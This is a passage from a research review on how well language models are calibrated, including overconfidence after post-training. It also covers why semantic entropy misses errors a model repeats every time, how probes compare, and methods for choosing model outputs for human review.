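*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models are calibrated. Suppose that, for a group of questions, 70% of a model's sampled answers to each question share one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of that meaning on those questions would reduce the training loss, so training should already have lowered it. This explanation holds only if the model can predict how its answers will divide among meanings before it writes any of them.

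They tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and using the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were almost all well calibrated, even small ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models, further training on example responses harmed calibration little, but training on preferences between pairs of responses harmed it a lot. Models were also poorly calibrated when they worked through a problem step by step. On school mathematics, the base models' most common answer was nearly always right but often only slightly more common than the next, so they were underconfident.

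Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used multiple-choice questions to measure the effect of post-training on six open models. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) from 6% to 19%. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised ECE to 22%. The models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points without retraining.

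Post-training could also make ranking harder. If it concentrates probability on one answer, the sampled answers agree on more questions, and those questions all tie at a semantic entropy of zero.

### Errors that the model repeats

Disagreement among samples can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They measured how well several scores separate correct answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that vary between samples. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from a model's internal activations.

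| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe on the model itself | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 89–98% | 81–93% |

The poor result for semantic entropy almost follows from its definition. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the samples don't disagree, so the error gets the lowest possible score and no correct answer can score lower.

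Repeated errors may matter more as models improve. In models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If semantic entropy had an AUROC of 90% on errors that vary and 45% on errors that repeat, its overall AUROC would be 79% when a quarter of the errors repeat and 68% when half do.

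Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same weakness in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 88% for Llama but 75% for Gemma. For Qwen, many right and wrong answers had an entropy near zero, and entropy had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 89% for a probe. On biomedical questions, discarding Ministral's most uncertain answers brought the error rate of the rest down to 15% only when very few answers were left. Combining entropy with a probe usually helped, but the probe needs labelled answers.

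A second model can expose some repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw scores before the softmax, which can still differ when all the samples agree. On trivia questions, this raised AUROC by more than 5% over semantic entropy.

### Choosing what people should label

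Studies that use these scores to choose which prompts or outputs people should label seem to be rare, and most of the evidence above comes from answers that already had labels. *ACT as Human* (2025) is one of the closest to test input selection. A language model labels the data, and the method estimates the probability that each label is wrong and uses it to sample items for human review within a fixed budget. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online retail products that decides whether a model should answer directly, reason first, or leave the case to a person. The human labels then help improve the system.

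The answer most likely to be wrong may not be the most useful one to check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much harm the error would do and how much the review costs. On its benchmark, when 20% of the outputs could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on the main measure as ranking by all four factors. Ranking by all four did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

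Choosing prompts for further training can lead to the same repetition as choosing inputs for classifiers. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) criticises an earlier method that labelled the most uncertain tasks first, because it would use the whole labelling budget on the hardest tasks and cover too few others. Its own method uses the model's confidence while also selecting a variety of tasks.

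*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) looks for failures without using uncertainty. It repeatedly picks the input farthest from those already tested. On 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text), this uncovered more failures within a limited budget. The best measure of distance was how well two texts compress together, which needs neither token probabilities nor repeated answers. The closest use of semantic entropy is in the active testing method of Liu and colleagues, which groups questions by their semantic entropy.
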